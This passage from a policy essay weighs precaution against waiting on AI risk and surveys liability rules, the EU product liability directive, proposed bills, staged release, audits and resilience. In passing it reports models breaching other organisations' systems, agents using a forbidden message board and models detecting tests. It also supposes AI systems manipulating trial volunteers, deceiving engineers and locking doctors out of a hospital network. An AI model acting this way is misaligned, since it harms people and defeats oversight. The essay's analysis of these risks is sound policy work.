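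Bommasani and colleagues' best example of a prediction worth acting on is the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change. It estimated that ignoring the problem could cost 5% of global economic output every year, or up to 20% if wider damage was included, while reducing emissions would cost about 1%. If the choice were simply between paying 1% and risking the whole loss, acting would make sense if the chance of a 5% loss were above one in five, or the chance of a 20% loss above one in twenty.

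They also argue that a government can miss its chance, as happened with the early internet, whose designers could have built in more security while it still served a small group of people who trusted one another. Bommasani and colleagues write that inaction now would be extremely harmful if the most extreme fears about AI are correct, though they are uncertain whether those fears are correct. Some experts think such harm is decades away, and in 2025 others thought it could come within months.

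The report's historical examples show that governments can wait too long to act on a risk that experts understand, though they are much weaker evidence about a risk that experts can describe but not measure. Physicists understood how carbon dioxide warms the planet long before the Stern Review. The US government required seat belts in new cars only from 1968, after car crashes had been killing people for decades.

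Bommasani and colleagues also recommend judging AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. This is a useful check on precaution, because a model adds little danger if its instructions for making a poison are no better than those in a library book.

### Acting now or waiting for a warning

A government that is unsure about a danger can often wait to see whether a clear warning comes. A simple model shows when waiting is sensible. Let $C$ be the cost of acting, $p$ the probability that the danger is real, $L$ the loss if it is real and nobody stops it, and $q$ the probability that, if the danger is real, a clear warning comes in time.

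Acting now costs $C$. If the government waits and the danger is not real, it pays nothing. If the danger is real and gives a warning, the government acts then and pays $C$. If it gives no warning, society suffers the loss $L$. The average cost of waiting is therefore

$p(1-q)L + pqC$

Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion, the danger it guards against could cause a loss of $1,000 billion, and there is a 2% chance that the danger is real. If a real danger would give a clear warning 90% of the time, waiting costs about $2.2 billion on average, much less than acting now. If the chance of a warning is only 30%, the average cost of waiting rises to about $14.1 billion, and acting now is cheaper. Waiting and acting cost the same when the chance of a warning, $q$, is about 50%.

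People who agree about how likely and how bad the danger is can still disagree about what to do, because they expect different amounts of warning. Bronwyn Howell's advice to wait for more information makes sense if warnings usually come in time. Advocates of precaution expect the damage to come before any warning, or so soon after it that nobody can respond.

The model also makes several assumptions that affect the answer:

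- The government can prevent the whole loss if it acts at all, before or after the warning.
- Acting costs the same at either time.
- There are no false warnings.
- A loss of $1,000 billion is exactly 1,000 times as bad as a loss of $1 billion.

The table changes some of the figures while keeping the possible loss at $1,000 billion:

| Case | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2% danger, 90% chance of a warning | $10 billion | $2.2 billion |
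| 2% danger, 30% chance of a warning | $10 billion | $14.1 billion |
| As above, but late action costs five times as much | $10 billion | $14.3 billion |
| As above with the original costs, but action prevents only half the loss | $20 billion | $17.1 billion |
| 0.5% danger, 30% chance of a warning | $10 billion | $3.5 billion |

The case for acting early depends heavily on whether the precaution works and hardly at all on whether late action costs more. With a 30% chance of a warning, the precaution has to prevent at least about 71% of the loss to be worth taking early. This is a serious problem for AI policy, because nobody can be that confident that, for example, a six-month pause would make the next model safe. Amodei makes a related point about the 2023 calls for a pause, which he thinks made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from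 them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about this from current models.

The last row of the table shows why the plausibility test matters. With these costs, waiting is cheaper whenever the danger has less than a 1% chance of being real, even if it would come without warning. Someone who wants to spend $10 billion on precaution therefore has to argue that the probability is above 1%, and people can't agree on whether a speculative risk is that likely.

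Even a sensible precaution will usually look wasteful afterwards. In 98 out of 100 cases like the one in the second row, the government will have spent $10 billion on a danger that was never real. Hindsight bias, which makes careless developers look worse in court, also makes careful regulators look foolish in the press.

People also disagree about what counts as a clear warning. Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning to the whole industry, although it hurt no one and did little economic damage. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks the existing legal system can deal with such attacks. If people can't agree that a warning has come, $q$ may be lower than the number of frightening incidents suggests.

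More information can also be worth paying for. With a 30% chance of a warning, the best choice is to act now for $10 billion. If better monitoring raised that chance to 90%, the government could wait at an average cost of $2.2 billion, so the monitoring would be worth up to about $7.8 billion.

### Reconciling precaution with innovation

Since 2013 a group of European companies has promoted an "innovation principle" as a counterweight to precaution. Under its mild form, EU officials should assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Under its strong form, which resembles permissionless innovation, regulators should allow a new technology unless opponents make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. This contradicts the strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the technology's proponents.

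Their mild forms are compatible. This becomes clear if one treats regulation as a problem in signal detection theory, which engineers developed to help radar operators decide whether a mark on the screen was an aircraft. A regulator can make two mistakes, restricting a safe model or allowing a dangerous one. To keep the average cost of mistakes as low as possible, the regulator should restrict the model if

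$\frac{\text{chance of this evidence if dangerous}}{\text{chance of this evidence if safe}} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of restricting wrongly}}{\text{cost of allowing wrongly}}$

With the figures from the last section, $(1-p)/p$ is 49. Restricting a safe model wastes $10 billion, and allowing a dangerous one costs $990 billion more than restricting it. The right-hand side is therefore about 0.5, so the regulator should restrict the model unless the evidence is at least twice as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

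The regulator might also have a safety test that safe models pass 90% of the time and dangerous models pass 10% of the time. A pass would then be nine times as likely from a safe model, so the regulator should allow a model that passes and restrict one that fails.

The answer changes if dangerous models pass the test 85% of the time. The regulator then learns almost nothing from the result and should restrict the model whether it passes or fails. This is the weak precautionary principle, under which doubt is no reason to delay action. But if the restriction would cost $50 billion instead of $10 billion, the right-hand side rises to about 2.6, and the regulator should allow the model whatever the result. This is the weak innovation principle, and it comes from the same formula with only the cost of the restriction changed.

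Doubts about tests of frontier models may partly explain why the debate over AI is so polarised. The models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and many people distrust tests that companies run on their own products. People who give the tests no weight have to rely on their own estimates of the downsides. They will tend to want either a ban or no restrictions at all, even if their estimates differ only slightly.

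The formula cannot settle the argument, because people dispute every number in it. It also has to be applied to a specific measure, since a ban and a reporting duty impose very different burdens. For general-purpose models, nobody can list all the uses and so calculate the total harm from allowing or restricting them. Some people also reject any trade-off. If someone gives human survival, or the freedom to innovate, infinite value, no evidence can change the result.

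### Current proposals, from a ban to low-regret steps

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026, comes closest to the strong principle. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be dissolved.

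The definition may be too broad for its purpose. Some models already match people on a wide range of written tasks, and the bill also covers systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might apply the ban to products that millions of people use at work.

The sponsors argue from evidence as well as ignorance. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office justified the bill with recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. Those incidents are evidence of a foreseeable risk, but the bill is still strongly precautionary because it bans a whole class of systems, including any that a developer might be able to prove safe.

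Whether such a ban makes sense depends mainly on how likely one thinks disaster is. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, who thinks the most likely outcome on the current path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Anyone who believes that should be willing to give up almost anything to avoid it. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and expects AI to cure most diseases would find a permanent ban very hard to justify. According to the newspaper, the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

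#### Amodei's speed limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants laws to slow it down. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, the government or outside testers would also examine models, and officials could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would work inside the companies.

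The most precautionary idea from Anthropic's CEO is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help build its successor. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The wait would apply even if no one had found anything wrong with the model. In that respect it resembles the catastrophe-limited principle, which justifies precaution by the size of the possible harm. Companies would also have to meet safety standards before training or releasing increasingly capable models, which would put part of the burden of proof on them.

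Amodei would keep the ordinary rules for compensation. He writes that companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from liability (quoted with approval in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If no careful company would have foreseen a harm, a developer could therefore be required to take precautions against it but not to pay compensation for it.

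The plan has critics on both sides. Asianet Newsable reports that some worry tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Casar replies that blog posts are nice but laws are better, and again calls for a ban on AI that people cannot control. The blogger thezvi supports the proposed risk assessments but doubts they would be effective, since a company that didn't take them seriously could easily write one that looked adequate.

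In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 would be more accurate. In his view, the only safe option is to stop the car.

In this comparison, slowing down helps only if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. Häggström in effect thinks the chance of a timely warning is close to zero, while Amodei thinks a slower pace would give researchers time to see further ahead.

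#### Anthropic's own delay

Anthropic also voluntarily postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. In The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay, so it is a clear example of precaution, though a fairly modest one. Asianet Newsable adds that the company moved more than 100 people to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those issues were ordinary and foreseeable, so the delay would have had some value even if the larger fears were mistaken.

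The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Häggström finds this absurdly short, and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain before the critical point. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks at most. If each wait lasted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the total would be 12 to 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By that estimate, the voluntary wait is far too short, and the proposed legal one might be just about long enough.

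Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. In October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement to investors would have carried legal risk, so the newsletter accepts that the company probably did delay something. But Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start training. A voluntary precaution that outsiders can't check gives the public little protection if the company changes its mind.

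#### Low-regret precautions

The mildest current proposals come from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan think the evidence justifies preparing for a slowdown, but they are not sure a slowdown would do more good than harm. They want the government to build the ability to slow AI research and decide later whether to use it.

They set five conditions for any measure in the meantime. As Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, explain, it should:

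- target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely;
- not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- not create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

They found 23 measures that they think qualify, including giving the government more information about automated AI research and developing technology that would let rival countries check whether each is keeping an agreement.

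The condition about cost largely avoids the argument over probability. In the model of acting and waiting, a $100 million precaution that prevented the same $1,000 billion loss would be worth taking early if the danger had more than about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being real, even with a 30% chance of a warning. But cheap measures are unlikely to prevent the whole loss. If this one prevented only 1% of it, acting early would be worthwhile only if the danger had more than about a 1.4% chance of being real, roughly the same threshold as for the $10 billion precaution.

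## Dealing with harms that nobody foresaw

Precautions won't prevent every harm, and some that occur anyway will be of a kind nobody had described. Legislators can still decide in advance who will pay for such harms and make it more likely that someone notices them early. Most of the tools for this require some foresight, though often much less than a foreseeability standard does.

### Making careful developers pay

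US courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and stay very risky even when everyone is careful. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay anyone the rubble hits, and someone who keeps a pet tiger must pay anyone it bites. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the development of frontier models the same way.

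Weil thinks courts ask too few questions in negligence cases. If someone in a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a smaller car would have been enough. In an AI case, a court would probably ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, not whether anyone should have released such a poorly understood model.

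Suppose a developer expects to make $300 million from a model that will cause, on average, $400 million of harm to other people even after every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the careful developer pays for none of that harm and goes ahead. Under strict liability it expects to lose $100 million, so it waits until it can make the model safer.

The doctrine still relies on foreseeability. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer academic article, quotes the legal test that an activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm". Weil also accepts that people are liable only for foreseeable harms that come from whatever makes the activity dangerous. Under this doctrine, a tiger's owner is liable if the tiger bites a visitor, but probably not if the visitor trips over the sleeping tiger.

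How much this matters depends on how a court describes the danger of frontier AI. Many surprising harms fall within the danger if it is that models act in ways their makers can't predict or control, but a new kind of harm falls outside it if the danger is help with weapons and hacking. A state legislature could avoid the problem by making developers strictly liable in specified cases, but someone would have to decide which cases to include.

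#### Can anyone deter a harm that nobody can imagine?

Strict liability can give a developer a reason to guard against harms it hasn't foreseen, because the developer can learn from its own record how often its models fail in ways it didn't foresee. Suppose that one in 20 of its releases has led to a strange new failure, at an average cost of $200 million. If it must pay for the harm, it should expect such failures to cost it $10 million per release, even without knowing what the next one will be. If a slower release costs $4 million and halves the expected harm, the developer saves $5 million in expected liability, for a net gain of $1 million.

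Under negligence, the company would have no such reason to slow down, because it wouldn't have to pay for harms nobody foresaw. The calculation is unreliable if the next failure is far larger than any on record. Even then, the people who were hurt can recover damages under strict liability, as long as the company has the money.

Strict liability could also deter useful work. Weil replies that if a model's benefits outweigh its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the liability. That is true only if the developer can charge for most of the benefits. Suppose the model above would also bring $500 million in benefits to people who never pay for it, such as patients who get a new medicine sooner. Society would gain a net $400 million from the release, but the developer would still hold the model back. Weil makes a similar point about safety research, which companies neglect because others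 get much of the benefit.

### Disasters too large to pay for

A developer can't pay more in damages than it and its insurers have. If that is $50 billion, the developer has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $100 billion one. After a large enough disaster, there may be no working courts, or nobody left to sue.

Weil would charge developers for near misses. In one example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover those injuries. The court would add punitive damages for the risk that a system that deceives people in this way could have caused a catastrophe too large to insure.

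This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and there are 1,000 near misses for each one. Courts could cover the full amount by charging $10 billion per near miss, which the developer can pay. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the charge would have to be $1 trillion each, 20 times what the developer can pay. Weil accepts this limit and would consider requiring government approval of new models in that case.

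Setting punitive damages of this kind also takes a good deal of foresight, although only after the near miss. In a case over the attack on Hugging Face, one expert might tell the court that an escape like that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to the $10 trillion catastrophe, which would put the punitive damages at $1 billion. Another might say 1 in 10 million, which would put them at $1 million. No court could check either estimate against experience.

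Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. In the clinical trial example, a company could train its system never to mislead volunteers but leave it just as likely to deceive its own engineers. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only if the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one.

Current US law is an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent exists for basing them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks courts have the power to change this but that legislation is more likely to do so.

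### Insurance and compensation funds

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that took a risk too lightly would then have to persuade a possibly more cautious insurer to cover it.

An insurance policy can cover a harm that nobody has named, provided the insurer hasn't excluded it. Existing policies cover some AI losses without mentioning AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, and point out that cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI when policies renew, because they find the risks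 too broad and obscure to price. Such exclusions would remove cover where it is most needed.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises a different objection, that strict liability would duplicate insurance people already have. If a patient's health insurance covers treatment after an accident and the developer must also insure against that bill, the patient pays for the same cover twice, once in premiums and again in the price of the product. Geistfeld argues that people could be worse off even if strict liability made AI safer.

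Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that courts should consider what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. By that test, strict liability is better suited to a robot that occasionally injures someone than to a fault that affects every customer on the same day, because insurers have trouble covering losses that happen all at once.

Governments can cover losses too large for private insurers. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks at nuclear and vaccine schemes, some of which work this way, as possible models for AI. A fund can pay victims without anyone deciding who should have foreseen the harm, but it gives developers little reason to be careful unless their contributions depend on their conduct. Tran also questions whether governments should spend public money on the risks of private AI companies, which do not clearly provide a public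 good as vaccination does.

### The EU's development risks defence

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is a new strict liability law that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from that date. It counts software as a product but excludes free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

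An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products on it, so whether it is defective depends partly on what was foreseeable. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court will presume one once the injured person shows that it is likely.

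Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, mainly for death, injury, and damage to property or private data. Hugging Face could not have claimed after the attack, and neither could someone whose only complaint was that a hiring tool had discriminated against them.

#### What the producer must prove

A producer can escape liability under the development risks defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". A recital in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text from shortly before signature, defines this knowledge as the most advanced accessible to anyone, not what the producer itself knew.

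The previous directive, from 1985, had a similar defence. The European Commission complained to the EU's top court that Britain's version turned strict liability into negligence, because it seemed to depend on what a reasonable producer would have known. The Commission lost in 1997, according to BIICL's *Commission v UK*, because the court thought British judges could interpret the law correctly. *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)* defines the standard as the most advanced knowledge in any industry, provided that knowledge was accessible at the time.

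This is much stricter than the rule that protected the anaesthetist, Dr Graham, who only had to know what competent colleagues generally knew. An AI developer couldn't defend itself by showing that most AI companies were unaware of a fault if a published paper in audiology or banking had revealed it. It might still have a defence if only a rival's staff knew of the fault and had kept it secret.

Suppose a company releases a voice assistant in January 2027. Its speech contains a faint, high tone that makes one brand of hearing aid amplify sound far too much, which damages a user's hearing in March. Nobody had thought of this danger, but any engineer with a good microphone could have recorded the tone. Could the defect "be discovered" in January?

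If the defence fails whenever instruments that could have found the defect existed, the company would have to pay for most unforeseen harms that a defect causes. If it fails only when somebody also had a reason to look, it is closer to the rules of negligence. The directive's text does not settle which reading is correct, and it does not mention the cost of looking. A developer might therefore have no defence for a fault that only 30 million test conversations would reveal, even if a court in a negligence case would excuse it from running them.

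#### How updates extend responsibility

A producer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A product stays within the producer's control as long as the producer can supply updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers normally keeps control for the model's whole life.

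Suppose researchers publish the cause of the hearing loss in June, the company doesn't fix it, and a second user loses hearing in September. The company has no defence, because the defect was public knowledge by September and the company could still have changed the software.

The wording leaves it unclear whether the company has a defence against the person injured in March. It refers to knowledge at release "or during the period" of the producer's control, and the defect became discoverable in June, while the company still had control. Read literally, the wording might remove the defence for the March injury too. But a court might well refuse to judge that injury by what became discoverable in June, for the reason Lord Justice Denning gave in his remark about 1954 spectacles.

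A model also legally becomes a new product when it receives a large enough update or undergoes enough continued learning. A model released in 2025 could therefore come under the directive later, even if its developer launches nothing new.

#### What member states may change

Member states can keep existing laws that deny producers the defence, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new exceptions for particular categories of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. They must notify the Commission of any new exception and wait up to six months for its non-binding opinion. A country could probably use this power to remove the defence for frontier models.

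Finland has gone without the defence for nearly four decades and plans to continue, according to CMS's *Transposition time updates*. Companies there are liable even for defects that nobody could have foreseen. Finland's experience shows that this rule is workable for ordinary products, but it is little evidence of how the rule would affect a developer whose model millions of people use. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that Germany keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products and that Hungary limits it for medicines.

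Less than four months before the deadline, only three countries had put the directive into national law. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December. Britain is outside the directive, but its Law Commission has provisionally proposed covering AI and keeping an updated version of the defence, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026).

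### A model bill for US states

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, offered US states a bill that at first looks tougher than the directive. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats a frontier model as a product and its harmful outputs as part of that product, whether or not anybody foresaw them. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, and following the state of the art wouldn't be a complete defence.

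The bill seems to dispense with foreseeability, but foreseeability would still matter a good deal. The injured person would still have to prove a defect under the state's existing law, and many states judge a product's design by its foreseeable risks. The bill also directs courts to consider whether the developer's safety measures suited the model's foreseeable risks and whether the developer's tests suited its foreseeable uses. Someone else's changes to a model can relieve the developer of liability only if the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen their effects.

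Two of the bill's provisions depend less on foresight. Courts would consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing in time to prevent the harm, so a stop button that nobody had time to press would not be enough. Developers would also have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. These records could reveal the cause of an injury that nobody expected when the company created them.

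The rules treat the two hearing aid users differently:

| Rule | Injured in March | Injured in September |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company probably owes nothing, because a careful company would not have checked | The company pays, because it ignored the June findings |
| EU directive with the defence | Depends on whether a fault nobody thought to look for "could be discovered" | The company pays |
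| EU directive without the defence, as in Finland | The company pays | The company pays |
| Model bill | The company pays only if state law treats the tone as a defect | The company probably pays, at least for failing to warn |

Even generous liability rules leave gaps. Weil points out that nobody could sue over AI interference in an election, because the damage is too diffuse. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. But a regulator who can act beforehand has an advantage when the harm is irreversible.

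### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold requires extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, as the tiers in the EU's code of practice do. The threshold can be general. For example, a law could require any model that can do 40-hour software tasks to get human approval before changing an outside computer system. That approval step could prevent the model from locking doctors out of a hospital network or stealing the answers to a test, even if nobody had predicted either.

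Somebody still has to foresee that this ability will be dangerous and that human approval will help. The measurement must also be precise enough. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the model could have been on either side of a 40-hour threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a worse problem arises if the law covers a company only once its model shows a dangerous property, because the company then has a reason not to look for that property. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to test for such properties.

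They also criticise thresholds based on training computation. OpenAI's small o1-mini model could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, yet it almost certainly fell below the proposed threshold of 10^26 operations. It is also hard to decide which computation to count, because a training run may fail and restart, and a model may continue to learn after release.

### Staged release and incident reporting

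In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and makes it more widely available if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault injures one user in 100,000. If the developer releases the model to 100 million people at once, the fault will injure about 1,000 of them. If it starts with a million people, about ten will be injured, and the developer has a chance to fix the fault before it injures the other 990. A first group of 10,000 would be too small to reliably reveal the fault, since there is about a 90% chance that nobody in it would be injured.

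The company must also notice the injuries. If 200 people in a million would have lost some hearing during the trial anyway, that number could easily vary by about 14 by chance, so ten extra cases wouldn't stand out.

Good incident reports can reveal the pattern. If 1% of people with hearing loss wear the affected brand of hearing aid, we would expect about two of the 200 ordinary cases to involve it. The ten extra cases would bring that to 12, which would be hard to miss. But someone has to record the brand before knowing that it matters, so reports should include more detail than seems necessary.

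A staged release is less useful for slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Developers also learn little about misuse from it if the first users are trustworthy. For example, the banks and technology companies that got early access to Claude Mythos were unlikely to misuse it. Nor can a staged release protect people from an irreversible catastrophe that happens the first time a model does something dangerous.

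Reporting duties can miss new harms if they cover only listed events, as most of the duties in California, New York and Illinois do. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers could instead report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous new tendency they find. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents using a forbidden message board. A report due at the end of June might have alerted outsiders before the attack in July, if someone at the company had recognised the agents' use of the board as a dangerous tendency. An annual report would probably have come too late.

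### Outside audits

An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own plan will miss whatever the plan left out. Someone who can read logs, talk to engineers and choose their own tests might ask why agents doing separate tasks were leaving each other notes. The model bill lists what independent testers need, including expertise, time and access to the AI model.

Auditors don't have to name a harm beforehand, but they have to recognise something odd, and they can read only a tiny sample of what a model does. They are also useful only if someone acts on their findings. Auditors can help prevent irreversible harm if they have the power to delay a release, or report to an official who does, but not if their report comes out a year later.

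Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the possibility of requiring outside audits for decisions that a company's own risk plan treats as especially risky. Auditing only those decisions would save money, but the company would first have to recognise the risk. Adding some inspections at random times would reduce that problem.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that regulation mainly target the company instead of the model or its uses. For example, the rules could apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the past year, or plans to this year. They compare this with US financial regulation, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

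A company with Anthropic's spending would be well above $1 billion, even though most of its 2026 models apparently fall below California's computation threshold. The rules could also cover research models that never leave the company, which the EU's AI Act does not handle well, and dangers that come from no single model. For example, a company might have a powerful agent without information about making viruses and a weak model with a lot of it, and they might be dangerous only when someone combines them.

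This approach requires legislators to predict that the biggest spenders will produce the most worrying surprises. That is much easier than predicting the surprises themselves, but the prediction may not stay true. If the cost of matching a model fell tenfold each year, abilities that cost $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years, and many small companies could afford them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They are less worried about large companies splitting themselves up to stay under the limit, because courts have long experience of seeing through such arrangements.

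Choosing which companies to regulate doesn't settle what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no firm position on this and describe options ranging from disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants. Disclosure would help officials learn about surprises, but it wouldn't stop an irreversible harm unless officials also had the power to act.

### Resilience

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society keeps functioning, or recovers quickly, when something goes wrong. In the example where a coding model locks doctors out of the hospital network, staff who can work from paper records for a day might still treat the stroke patient in time. Paper records would also help after a flood or an ordinary software fault,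 so the hospital can prepare them without foreseeing what the model will do.

This also makes resilience easier to justify financially. Suppose a hospital loses its network once every five years, from all causes, and each failure costs $10 million. If backup procedures cost $500,000 a year and halve the damage, they save $1 million a year on average, so they are worth having even if AI never causes a failure.

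Planners still have to foresee which services people can't do without and what those services depend on. A backup that runs on the same model as the system it replaces could fail for the same reason. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. If they are right, hospitals and power companies may have time to prepare, though they would have much less time to prepare for an attack program that doubles its reach every hour.

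Ball and Ramakrishnan think massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified if highly dangerous abilities spread widely, and they expect the defenders to need frontier models too. But some things cannot be replaced if they are lost. For example, better preparation in 1950 could not have provided a substitute for the ozone layer.

### Which tools work for which harms

The ratings below assume that companies comply and that courts or regulators can enforce the rules.

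| Tool | Known risk | Reasonably foreseeable risk | Speculative risk | Unforeseen harm | If the harm is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Compensates victims but deters only a little | Weak, and useless if nobody can sue |
| Strict liability with the development risks defence | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Only if the defect was discoverable | Weak, for the same reasons |
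| Punitive damages for near misses | Moderate | Moderate | Useful if near misses are common | Weak, because a court must describe the catastrophe | Useful if near misses come first |
| Capability thresholds | Strong | Strong | Useful if someone has chosen the right ability | Only if a general safeguard happens to work | Useful, because safeguards start before the harm |
| Staged release | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Strong if the harm appears quickly and someone notices | Useful only if early cases are small |
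| Incident reporting | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong if companies must report surprises | Useful only through near misses |
| Outside audits | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate if auditors can look freely | Useful if someone can act on the findings in time |
| Company-based regulation | Depends on the duties | Depends on the duties | Useful for gathering evidence | Useful for revealing surprises | Useful only with a power to stop or restrict |
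| Resilience | Strong | Strong | Strong for essential services | Strong for essential services | Limits the spread but can't restore what is lost |
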